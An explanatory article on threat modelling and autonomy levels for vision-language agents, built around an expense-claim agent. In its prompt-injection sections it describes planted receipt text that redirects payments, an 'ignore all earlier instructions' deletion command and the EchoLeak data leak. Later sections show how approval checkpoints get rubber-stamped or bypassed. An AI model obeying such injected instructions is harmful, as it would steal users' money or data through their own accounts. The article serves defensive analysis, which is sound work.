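# Threat modelling and autonomy levels for agents built on vision-language models

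## Vision-language agents and what a threat model contains

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and produces text. The text may describe a picture or encode an action, such as a click at a certain point on a screen. A vision-language agent is a system in which a VLM repeatedly observes an environment through images and acts on it. Companies sell such agents for office work, and researchers build robots on the same principle. A threat model is a structured account of how an adversary could harm a system. It covers what is worth protecting, who might attack it and by which route, how likely an attack is, and how much damage it would do. Vision-language agents need one because they take in content from strangers and act on it using their owners' accounts.

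The word "agent" has no settled meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) present several definitions, including OpenAI's "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which makes independence part of the term. For security work, it is more useful to define an agent by its loop of observing and acting, without requiring independence. Autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, is then a property that a developer can raise or lower on the same system.

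### One cycle of the loop

Before the loop starts, the developer writes a standing system prompt that sets out the agent's role, tools and rules, and the user types a request. The software around the model takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a single input with the system prompt, the request and usually some record of earlier steps. The model returns text that encodes an action, such as a click at given coordinates or a string to type, and the software carries it out. The screen changes, the software takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats.

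OSWorld is a widely used test environment that runs a full desktop inside a virtual machine. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the agent receives screenshots, sometimes with an accessibility tree (the machine-readable list of on-screen elements that screen readers use), and issues mouse movements, clicks, scrolls and key presses. An episode ends when the benchmark signals completion, something crashes or the agent runs out of allowed steps.

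Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, a study of agents that act on pictures and physical scenes, write one pass through the model as a formula. With *p* for the system prompt, *u* for the user's instruction, *v* for the image and *A* for the resulting plan of action, it reads:

*f*((*p*, *u*), *v*) → *A*

The prompt and the instruction usually stay fixed through a task while *v* changes at every step, so a fault in the image passes directly into the plan. Some faults arise without an attacker. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* that agents sometimes have to take screenshots at a set resolution, which can lose detail. On a photographed receipt, the lost detail may be a decimal point. A page can also change between the screenshot and the click, a difficulty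 that XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) call streaming interaction in *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of long desktop tasks.

Computer-use agents, browser agents and robots all run this cycle. A computer-use agent works a whole computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and a browser agent does the same within a browser. Working through the screen is practical because developers no longer need to build a dedicated connection to every application, as Franzen (2026) explains of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. It also reduces control, because a dedicated connection can limit an agent to three functions, while an agent at the screen can press any button its user could.

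A robot agent receives camera frames instead of screenshots and performs physical operations instead of clicks. The household agents that Chang and colleagues tested choose from operations such as grab, place, open, close and cook. Anyone walking past can also put text in a robot's view by carrying a printed sign.

### The expense agent

An employee might ask an office agent to file an expense claim for last week's trip. The agent opens the employee's mailbox and finds the receipts that hotels, restaurants and taxi firms have sent as photographs or scans. It reads the dates and amounts from these images, then fills in a claim form in a browser where the employee is already logged in. Finally, it attaches the images and presses "submit", which can trigger a payment.

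This is realistic today. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own example of high-volume work for the model is reading incoming invoices and entering the details into accounting software. One task in *OSWorld 2.0* is a reimbursement claim based on noisy receipts. The agent has to follow a tutorial in a PDF, operate an old-fashioned portal, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a new email that arrives midway, and notice an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

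### How capable the agents are

*OSWorld 2.0* contains 108 workflows of this length. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours to complete one, roughly 48 times the median for the original OSWorld. At launch in June 2026, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them. The same model scored 83.5% on the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, a version of the older benchmark.

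Scores published since then look much higher, partly because many of them use a different metric. Epoch AI explains that binary accuracy counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint, of which there are about 27 per task, while the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. A claim with the right dates, amounts and attachments but the wrong payee would earn a good partial score and a binary score of zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% for that model. The closest comparison is Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, but it is a loose one because OpenAI used only the offline subset of a later release of the tasks, as the leaderboard site Steel.dev notes.

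The table draws on the figures that Steel.dev has collected and on those that Vellum, a software vendor, reproduces from Anthropic.

| Model | Who ran the test | Every checkpoint passed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline subset | – | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | 31.4% | 68.3% |
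| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, in its comparison with Fable 5.1 | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Claude Opus 5 appears twice in the table, and its strict scores differ by eight points. That gap is wider than the one between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's own comparison, so the ranking deserves little weight. The overall improvement is clearer, with the best agents going from finishing about a fifth of these workflows to finishing between a third and two fifths. The table probably understates the current state of the art, since Anthropic claims improvements in vision for its newer models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI claims better computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. People still appear to be well ahead on long tasks.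 In *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, Ellis reports significant gaps between agents and people on a November 2026 benchmark covering six platforms, from Windows to iOS.

How an agent fails matters more for security than its score. The agents that XLANG Lab tested at launch were good at operating buttons and menus, but they lost track of stated constraints, missed information that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped verification. They spent under 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Being able to operate the interface is enough to carry out an attacker's instruction, and these agents skipped the checking that might have stopped it.

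### Assets, adversaries, entry points and trust boundaries

Assets are the things their owner wants to protect. For the expense agent, the obvious asset is the company's money. The employee's logged-in session is another, because it gives access to past claims and bank details as well as the form. The mailbox is an asset because it holds correspondence unrelated to expenses. The accuracy of the expense records is also an asset, since accountants and tax authorities rely on them.

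A threat model should include an adversary and state what that person can and cannot do. Chang and colleagues assume a rather weak adversary, who has no access to the model's internals and cannot alter the system prompt or the user's instruction. This adversary can only change what the agent will see, by uploading a doctored image or leaving a note in a room. That description fits quite well an outsider who uses an image editor to make a false receipt and emails it to the employee. A dishonest employee is a different adversary, who has less to gain from tricking the agent through a picture because he or she can type to it directly.

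Entry points are the places where an adversary's material can get in. Receipt images are the most obvious, but the agent also takes in email text, attached PDFs, the expense portal's pages and the request box. Anything that appears in a screenshot counts, including a notification that pops up over the form.

A trust boundary is a point where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of a system. In the expense agent, one such boundary lies between the mailbox and the model's input, where a stranger's image joins the employee's request. Another lies between the model's output and the browser. The portal receives clicks from a session that the employee opened, and it cannot distinguish clicks the employee wanted from those caused by a line of text on a receipt. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on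 behalf of someone who has none. Money can therefore go to the wrong person even when all of the portal's access controls work correctly.

### Prompt injection

The typical attack across the first of these boundaries is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in a model's input to make it act against the wishes of its developer or user. Chen and colleagues call the injection direct when the malicious instructions are in the user's own input. Their example is a command telling an operating system's built-in agent to ignore all earlier instructions and delete every file in the Documents folder. The dishonest employee would use direct injection, perhaps by typing that the spending limit does not apply today.

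In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while doing its task. The user has made an ordinary request and is one of the victims. Visual prompt injection is indirect prompt injection carried by an image, a rendered page or a physical scene. On a receipt, it might be a line of small grey type under the total, worded like a notice from the expense system that the payee's bank details have changed and need updating before submission.

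A VLM can follow instructions printed on a receipt because nothing in the input it processes reliably records who wrote what. The model splits text into tokens, which are short fragments of words, and images into small patches. It represents both as lists of numbers and processes them together to predict the next piece of output. A conventional database can receive a command and its data through separate channels, so that the data never runs as a command, but a VLM has no equivalent separation. Developers can label the parts of the input and train the model to give the system prompt priority. This makes the model more likely to follow the system prompt but doesn't guarantee it, and an attacker can look for wording or images that overcome the training.

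Images make the problem harder than text does. Software can put markers around text from a web page, but words in a photograph are part of the scene, and their meaning depends on their position and surroundings. Chang and colleagues stress that pixels carry no provenance. They give the example of a "TURN RIGHT" sign in three driving scenes. In one, following the sign takes the car around a roadblock. In another, the sign belongs to a car park and is irrelevant to the trip. In the third, following it sends the car off a cliff. Because the wording is the same each time, they classify such signs by the consequences of following them. That is sensible for a researcher who knows how each scene ends, but it is of little help to an agent that has to choose before it knows the outcome.

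An agent cannot safely ignore every instruction it finds in an image, because some are legitimate and necessary for its task. A car that disregarded all signs would be dangerous, and Chang and colleagues count the loss of legitimate cues as an error, alongside following a false one. In the reimbursement task from *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent must follow the tutorial and take account of an email that arrives midway, both of which it finds while working. The expense agent has to let a receipt determine the amount of a claim but not the payee. Somebody has to write the rule for what each source may influence, because the model does not come with one.

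Researchers measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a stated goal. Suppose a tester sends the expense agent 100 doctored receipts. In 40 cases the agent's plan mentions the false notice, in 12 it opens the page for bank details, and in 3 it submits a payment to the attacker. The success rate is 40%, 12% or 3%, depending on which of these goals the tester chose. Chang and colleagues count an injection as successful when the agent's plan moves closer to the attacker's goal than to the user's, on a score that combines the order of steps, the overlap in content and the similarity in meaning. This is a reasonable way to detect influence, but it can count a success where no harmful action would have gone through. Help Net Security, relaying OpenAI's results, says GPT-6.1 Terra "held up well" under prompt injection, but the phrase is of little use in a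 threat model without a stated goal and a count of attempts.

### Likelihood and impact

The likelihood of an attack is the probability that it happens and succeeds within some period. It depends on both the attack success rate, which assumes an attempt has been made, and the number of attempts, which the attacker partly controls if the agent opens outside email. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1% and 100 doctored receipts, that probability is about 63%, so a rate that looks negligible in testing may still matter in deployment. Real attempts are not independent, because an image that failed once may well fail again and an attacker can learn from failures, so the formula gives an order of magnitude at best.

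Impact is how much harm a successful attack causes. For the expense agent, it depends on permissions, meaning the accounts, tools, files and devices the agent can reach. A false amount on one claim costs the company perhaps a hundred euros, which it may recover. Changed bank details could divert every later reimbursement until somebody notices.

Supervision affects both quantities. If the agent only fills in the form and the employee presses "submit", an employee who looks can still stop the attack after the grey line on the receipt has misled the model. If the agent submits the form itself and the employee sees only a monthly summary, there is no such check. Only the user's role differs between the two arrangements, which is why a common scale of autonomy names its five levels after that role, from operator to observer.

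## Scales of autonomy and how an agent is placed on them

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) introduced the five-level scale from operator to observer in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They argue that developers should choose an agent's autonomy deliberately instead of letting it rise with capability. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts the same five levels. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) made level 2 an entry requirement for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, their catalogue of 30 widely used agents. Other scales rate an agent by its capabilities, software structure or source code, and they can give the same agent quite different ratings.

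### The five user roles

Feng and colleagues describe the same agent five times. Its model operates graphical interfaces about as well as OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent of 2025. The agent has tools for navigating interfaces, browsing the web, running code and writing documents, and it shares an ordinary computer with its user. Each time, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

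At level 1, the user is an operator and does the planning. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button and completes lines of code. It acts only when the user invokes it or approves a suggestion. At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, and the user may keep the data analysis and give the agent the reading. They work in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.

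A level 3 agent plans and does most of the work, and consults the user on questions such as which literature to examine more closely. The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly. At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan only to inform the user, chooses its own datasets, and returns to the user when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action. Users can specify in advance which actions need their approval. At level 5, the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off switch. The agent works around every obstacle and delivers a finished report.

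The table applies the levels to the expense agent, with the controls that Feng and colleagues consider essential at each.

| Level | User's role | Essential control | The expense agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User plans, and invokes or approves actions | Reads a receipt on request while the employee fills in the form |
| 2 | Collaborator | Handover in both directions, shared view of progress | Fills in part of the form and gives up the browser when asked |
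| 3 | Consultant | A way to give detailed feedback | Prepares the claim, asks which project to charge, and checks before submitting |
| 4 | Approver | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | Prepares the claim alone and waits for approval to submit |
| 5 | Observer | Emergency off switch | Submits the claim and records it in a log |

Real configurations can fall between the levels. Suppose the expense agent asks for a password when the session expires but submits payments without asking. It lacks the approval control that level 4 requires, but it isn't at level 5 because the user still has to enter the password. Anyone rating such an agent has to decide which interaction should determine its level, and for security it should be the payment.

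Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent. If a travel-booking agent requests work from the expense agent and approves its claims, the expense agent operates at level 4 even though no person sees the payment. A threat model that relies on an approver should therefore specify who or what the approver is.

### Autonomy, capability and permissions

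Capability is what an agent is technically able to do, regardless of what its developer allows. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent can operate at a low level of autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task.

They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention for an action and carry it out. In practice, an agent's tools limit its agency. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. For a threat model, the useful part of agency is what a developer can list as permissions.

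The expense agent's capability, permissions and autonomy can each change while the others stay the same. A better model raises its capability. Access to the employee's whole mailbox, instead of one folder of receipts, widens its permissions. Removing the confirmation before "submit" increases its autonomy. The last two changes call for different defences because wider mailbox access gives an attacker more to steal, while removing the confirmation takes away a chance to stop the theft of money.

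*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy differently, as the most complex task an agent can complete from start to finish above a chosen success rate. By that definition, the expense agent becomes more autonomous whenever its vendor improves the model, even if the employee still approves every claim. This helps a manager decide what to delegate, but a security engineer can't use it to determine who could stop a bad payment.

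Even the level names are inconsistent between scales. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a scale by Morris and colleagues that puts "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3, because its level names describe the AI's role. Feng and colleagues put the two in the opposite order because their level names describe the user's role. A contract that requires "a level 3 agent" should specify which scale it uses.

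### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body, such as a government agency, non-profit organisation or company, certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give it a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The certifier would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. Other developers and agents could use the certificate to help predict how the agent will behave in a larger system.

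The certificate applies only to a stated set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools, and to a stated operating environment. If either changes, the developer has to renew it, though a minor change could go through a faster review. This is the best feature of the proposal because it ties the autonomy level to a particular system, but it is also likely to take the most work to enforce. A browser agent's environment includes websites that other companies redesign without notice, and someone would have to decide which redesigns require renewal.

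A single maximum level may also be too coarse. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that use their owners' accounts, recommends certifying agents for each task separately, so that an agent allowed to compare products is not automatically allowed to pay for them. It calls for stricter standards for taking action than for processing information, and stricter still for actions that are irreversible or financially material. The expense agent would then need separate certification for reading a receipt and for submitting a claim.

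### Allowed autonomy and capability at ExxonMobil

A certificate would set a maximum level, but somebody still has to choose the level for a particular use. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) offer a procedure that they developed at the oil company ExxonMobil. They complain that existing scales often conflate what an agent can do with what it is allowed to do, which is hardly fair to Feng and colleagues, who make the same separation. But Zheng and Dong's group are right in their more specific criticism that the user-role scale lacks a method for assessing capability or weighing the consequences of a given level.

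Zheng and colleagues use two scales. The capability levels, C1 to C5, start with models that recognise patterns when called (C1) and advisers that help people decide (C2). A C3 agent plans and calls tools to complete a task that a person has defined, a C4 agent works out an open-ended workflow from a goal, and a C5 agent could run an entire operation, monitoring itself and adapting. The allowed levels, A1 to A5, describe what the organisation authorises:

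- A1: the agent performs a single bounded task when a person calls it.
- A2: the agent gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- A3: the agent carries out a workflow under supervision. Its actions need approval, or must be reversible, or must come with some way to limit the damage.
- A4: people set the goal and the constraints but do not approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible.
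- A5: people set policies and the agent makes the operational decisions.

The decision flowchart begins with the capability of the whole system, which limits its autonomy level. A C3 system can receive at most A3, and a C4 system at most A4. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether the actions can be reversed, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider lower levels, down to A1. A system whose risk is unacceptable even at A1 needs a redesign before deployment.

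One of the company's deployed systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising component calls one sub-agent to locate the gap, another to read the job logs for the cause, and a third to start a repair. Each sub-agent on its own is at C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the combination C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates the work. This difference is a good reason to rate whole systems instead of their parts.

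The company nevertheless kept the system at A3. A backfill job, which reloads missing data, can corrupt other data pipelines or waste computing resources, so a person approves consequential actions and can reverse them. Zheng and colleagues considered A3 defensible because people can check the outputs against independent records, the chains of reasoning are short and the repairs are reversible. They thought A2, with the system recommending repairs and people running them, would also have been viable. Reversibility is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because one of the dangers they list is a silent decline in data quality, which people cannot reverse until they notice it.

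Another system supports engineers in oil and gas fields. Among other tasks, it uses vision-language analysis to read engineering drawings and pump performance cards. Its capability is C3, but the company allows it only A2 because its conclusions often depend on engineering judgement and installing wrongly sized equipment down a well cannot be undone. These two cases show that reviewers can apply the procedure. Zheng and colleagues do not report whether it reduced errors, and the procedure relies on the company's existing questionnaire for the decisive question about acceptable risk.

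The capability ceiling is also somewhat unreliable, because the C levels describe kinds of ability without requiring a success rate. The expense agent plans a workflow from a goal, which suggests C4, but the best agents pass every checkpoint on at most about two fifths of the long workflows in *OSWorld 2.0*. A reviewer who accepted C4 would set the ceiling at A4, even though the agent might get most of its harder expense claims wrong.

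The same label can also mean different things on different scales. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has its own levels, A0 to A4. Its A2 agent may take a consequential action after a person approves it, whereas an A2 agent at ExxonMobil may only advise. Its A3 agent takes consequential actions autonomously within set bounds, which is closer to ExxonMobil's A4.

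### NVIDIA's scale and the paths that data can take

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* rates the structure of the software, specifically how freely a model chooses what happens next, and does not consider the user. At level 0, one request produces one call to one model. At level 1, it produces several calls in a fixed order. At level 2, a model chooses between branches at fixed points, but the workflow contains no loops. At level 3, the model decides freely whether, when and how to call tools, and can revise its own plan. NVIDIA includes computer-use agents among its examples of level 3.

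The levels are meant to show whether an engineer can trace untrusted data in advance. A level 2 workflow with three decision points and four branches at each has 4³ = 64 paths, and an engineer can check them all for one that leads from a stranger's email to a payment. An agent that chooses among ten plausible actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible paths, which is too many to list, so NVIDIA recommends controls that operate while the agent runs. One is taint tracing, which marks a run as soon as untrusted data enters it and then blocks sensitive tools or requires a person to authorise them again.

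In the expense agent, the first receipt image taints the run. Every later action, including the submission, may depend on that image, so taint tracing would require approval of every claim. A developer could avoid this by rebuilding the system at NVIDIA's level 1. A model would extract the date and amount from the image, and ordinary software would pass those two values to the expense portal and take the payee from the staff records. An attacker could still falsify the amount, but no wording on a receipt could change the bank account that gets paid. The rebuilt system might run all year without supervision, which would put it at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale but level 1 on NVIDIA's.

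According to NVIDIA, most of the risk lies in an agent's tools, so a higher autonomy level does not in itself mean a higher risk. An agent that chooses its steps freely but has no sensitive tools can do little beyond misinforming its user. The level indicates how hard the security analysis will be, and the engineer assesses the tools separately.

### Rating an agent from its code

Placing an agent by its behaviour requires running it, which involves cost and danger. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried reading the source code instead, rating an agent as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact: the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the software orchestrates its agents, how it involves people, and what it lets people observe.

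The method was developed for AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and uses particular settings as evidence of autonomy. One setting controls human input and can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Another determines whether code runs inside a container that protects the rest of the machine. Three researchers scored ten applications. By consensus, they gave eight the higher rating for actions and seven the higher rating for human involvement, which corresponds to never consulting the user.

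The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P* is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The overall value was 0.64, which they call substantial. It was 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. Actions, the attribute most relevant to damage, were the hardest to read from the code because developers can add tools of their own that the framework's settings don't reveal.

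Screen-operating agents would probably make that problem worse. The expense agent may have only three registered tools, for taking a screenshot, clicking and typing. These count as preconfigured tools, which get the middle rating, but in a logged-in browser the agent can use them to do nearly anything the employee can, which is a reason to give it the higher rating.

The settings for human involvement can mislead too. In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" seek human input may still continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. Feng and colleagues object more generally that code does not show how agent and user interact. Cihon and colleagues concede much of this. They ask whether an agent that requires approval after every mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that asks only after several searches have failed, and say it may depend on which actions need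 approval. Code inspection takes little enough effort to be used for screening many agents, and it can expose a missing control, but an approval setting in the code is weak evidence that anyone supervises the agent.

### The expense agent on the four scales

None of these researchers rated an expense agent, but their definitions are enough to place one reasonably on their scales. The table compares a version in which the employee approves each claim with one that submits claims itself and sends a monthly summary.

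| Scale | Employee approves each claim | Employee sees a monthly summary |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C4 | C4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | A3 | A4 |
| NVIDIA | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Cihon and colleagues, human involvement | Middle | Higher |
| Cihon and colleagues, actions | Middle or higher | Middle or higher |

Removing the approval changes only the ratings that depend on the user. NVIDIA's level stays at 3 because the model chooses its clicks just as freely with or without supervision. The capability level stays the same because the agent's abilities haven't changed. Even the move from A3 to A4 is debatable, since Zheng and colleagues accept reversibility in place of approval. If the finance department can recall a payment, the unsupervised version might still qualify for A3. The user-role level and NVIDIA's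 level complement each other in a threat model because the first indicates who might stop an attack and the second indicates how hard it is to predict where the attacker's data will go.

### Hard cases from the Agent Incident Registry

The placements so far concern an agent's design. Incidents are harder to place, because a product may be able to run at several levels and the level in use may be missing from the incident report. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) sorts the agents in 487 publicly disclosed events into assistants, approval-gated copilots, semi-autonomous systems and fully autonomous systems. It codes the authority that the agent exercised in the event, not the maximum that the product's marketing promises.

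In June 2025, researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential data without the user clicking on anything in the email. Copilot retrieved the email automatically while answering a request from the user. The registry classes the system as an assistant, its lowest level, because it was responding to its user and had no ongoing task of its own. This follows the registry's rule, but the agent still leaked data without anyone approving the transfer. Feng and colleagues list Microsoft Copilot as an example of level 1, where the user's invocation is a key control, but in EchoLeak that invocation led Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email.

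The Remoteli bot, recorded in 2022, is at the other end. It ran in a continuous loop, selecting and publishing text in response to messages it monitored, and no person checked a post before it appeared. The registry therefore classes it as fully autonomous. As a posting bot, it had access to far less than an office assistant that can use company email. If it passed each message to a model and posted the reply, it would rank near the bottom of NVIDIA's scale, because its data always followed the same path. An organisation that ranked the two systems by the registry's label alone would examine the bot before the assistant, which is probably the wrong order.

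*Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale by Mirsky on which a level 2 agent executes well-defined sub-tasks, while a level 3 agent also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands over to a person. The agents in the study could send email and run shell commands, but they did not reliably hand over, so they stayed below level 3. A low rating on this scale can mean that an agent is unaware of its limits, which is a reason to supervise it more closely.

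An incident report should record what the agent did, so the registry's rule is right for reconstructing an event. If the employee approved the fraudulent claim, the expense agent was an approval-gated copilot that day, however it was marketed. The rule doesn't suit planning, because no event has happened yet and an attacker can wait until someone switches the approvals off. For platforms on which customers build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues instead assess the most capable version that a customer can readily configure. A threat model should likewise use the highest autonomy that its own deployment permits.

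Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the registry's differences in harm rates as an effect of autonomy. Among 336 records in which a generative system acted, the share with real harm was 54% for fully autonomous systems, 24% for semi-autonomous systems, and 8% for both copilots and assistants. But 76 of the 83 records on assistants come from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which seldom involve a real victim, compared with 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the groups in the full catalogue to the same mix of sources, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. Some of the groups are tiny, so the adjusted figures are fragile too. The records also cannot be used to separate the effect of autonomy from that of permissions, because the agents' access to tools is unknown in all 487. The registry's compilers work for a company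 that sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest they disclose.

### Whether one number hides too much

EchoLeak and Remoteli support the general objection to levels that a single number cannot represent permissions, duration, reversibility and supervision, which vary separately. Even the simple scheme of Cihon and colleagues, with three grades on each of five attributes, allows 3⁵ = 243 profiles, which a five-level scale would have to reduce to five. Two expense agents can both be rated level 4 even if one works in a folder of receipts for ten minutes and the other works in the chief executive's mailbox for six months.

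Safin and Balta (2026) address part of this objection in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* by adding a second scale. They adapt the five user-role levels for autonomy and define five levels of agency, from reasoning over text that the user supplies to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. They insist that an action's reversibility does not depend on who authorises it, so a transfer is no easier to recall if an employee approved it. They also argue that the two scales constrain each other in practice, because when people have fewer chances to correct errors, an agent can work reliably only if its agency stays within what the model can handle alone.

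A single autonomy level also describes agents with checkpoints poorly. A checkpoint is a fixed pause for human review, and it moves the agent towards level 4 only at the step where it occurs. The expense agent may wait for approval before "submit" but open emails and visit web pages without asking, which puts it at level 4 for payments and, in effect, at level 5 for everything before them. An instruction hidden in a receipt could get the agent to copy the mailbox to an outside website without triggering the approval step.

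A defender of levels can reasonably reply that the number was only meant to start a review. Zheng and colleagues stress that lawyers and risk managers, as well as engineers, have to apply these scales, and that people misapply or ignore a system that is too complicated. A level 5 rating on an agent that makes payments should prompt somebody to ask about limits and recovery. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose also describe the agent's tools and environment alongside its level.

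The reply fails when the level determines how much review an agent receives. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy, which it presents as a design choice, not a finding. Under such a rule, an assistant like the one in EchoLeak would get the fewest tests, despite its access to confidential email. Reviewers who start from the level may never examine the agent's permissions.

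The reply also fails when an agent changes after its rating. If the employee connects the expense agent to a shared company drive, the employee is still its approver and the level is still 4, but a doctored receipt now puts many more files at risk. In principle, a certificate would lapse if somebody reported the new connection. The reply also offers little help with comparisons, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge with an example. A level 5 agent that can earn money on its own looks more dangerous than a level 4 agent that cannot, but the risks are similar if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do the same.

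A practical approach is to assign levels to actions and list the agent's other properties beside them. The entry for the expense agent might list level 4 for submitting a claim, level 5 for reading mail and browsing, access to one mailbox and one portal, sessions of a few minutes, and payments that the finance department can recall until the next payroll run. The level 4 rating still assumes that the employee reads each claim before approving it, which people do not always do.

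## How much supervision people give agents, and what approval catches

De facto autonomy is the autonomy an agent has in use, and it exceeds the configured level whenever people approve actions without scrutiny. For example, if an employee presses "approve" without opening the receipt, the expense agent has the freedom of level 5 even though it is set to level 4. Measuring de facto autonomy requires records of what people did, and most of those records concern programmers.

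### Anthropic's data on coding sessions

Much of the data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%.

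Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of security. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five listed reasons was stopping a dangerous action, though some corrections may have done so.

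The longest turns also got longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic takes this as evidence that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models.

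The data cover only Anthropic's products, and the company's own model did much of the classification. On the interface that other companies use to build agents, 73% of individual tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because the model sometimes classified calls as involving a person when they didn't. The rise in auto-approval may also reflect who kept using the product rather than growing trust. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, and some of them may have been willing to skip approvals from the start.

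### What carries over to agents that work by sight

Anthropic warns that software is unusually easy to supervise from a distance, because programmers can test code, compare versions and review everything before release. But to check an expense claim, a person has to open each photograph and compare it with the form. No automated test flags a wrong payee, and anyone watching the agent has to interrupt it before it presses "submit". We can therefore infer little about office agents from the 40% and 9% figures.

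The habit of approving similar requests without careful checking is more likely to carry over, since it depends on repetition and not on code. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) worried about permissions at first, "But after a while, I feel like, okay, it's asking for similar permissions." People may not notice that they are doing this. In the 12-person preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight, so asking employees whether they read their claims would not settle whether they do.

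Agents that work by sight may well make the habit worse. A programmer can read the command that a coding agent wants to run, but a screen agent's next action may be a click at certain coordinates, which a reviewer can't judge without knowing what is there. Small actions also add up to many approval requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents on WASP, a benchmark built on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Agents that needed approval for every consequential action averaged between 1 and 3.65 requests per task, for tasks as simple as posting a comment or upvoting a post.

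### Testing whether approval is real

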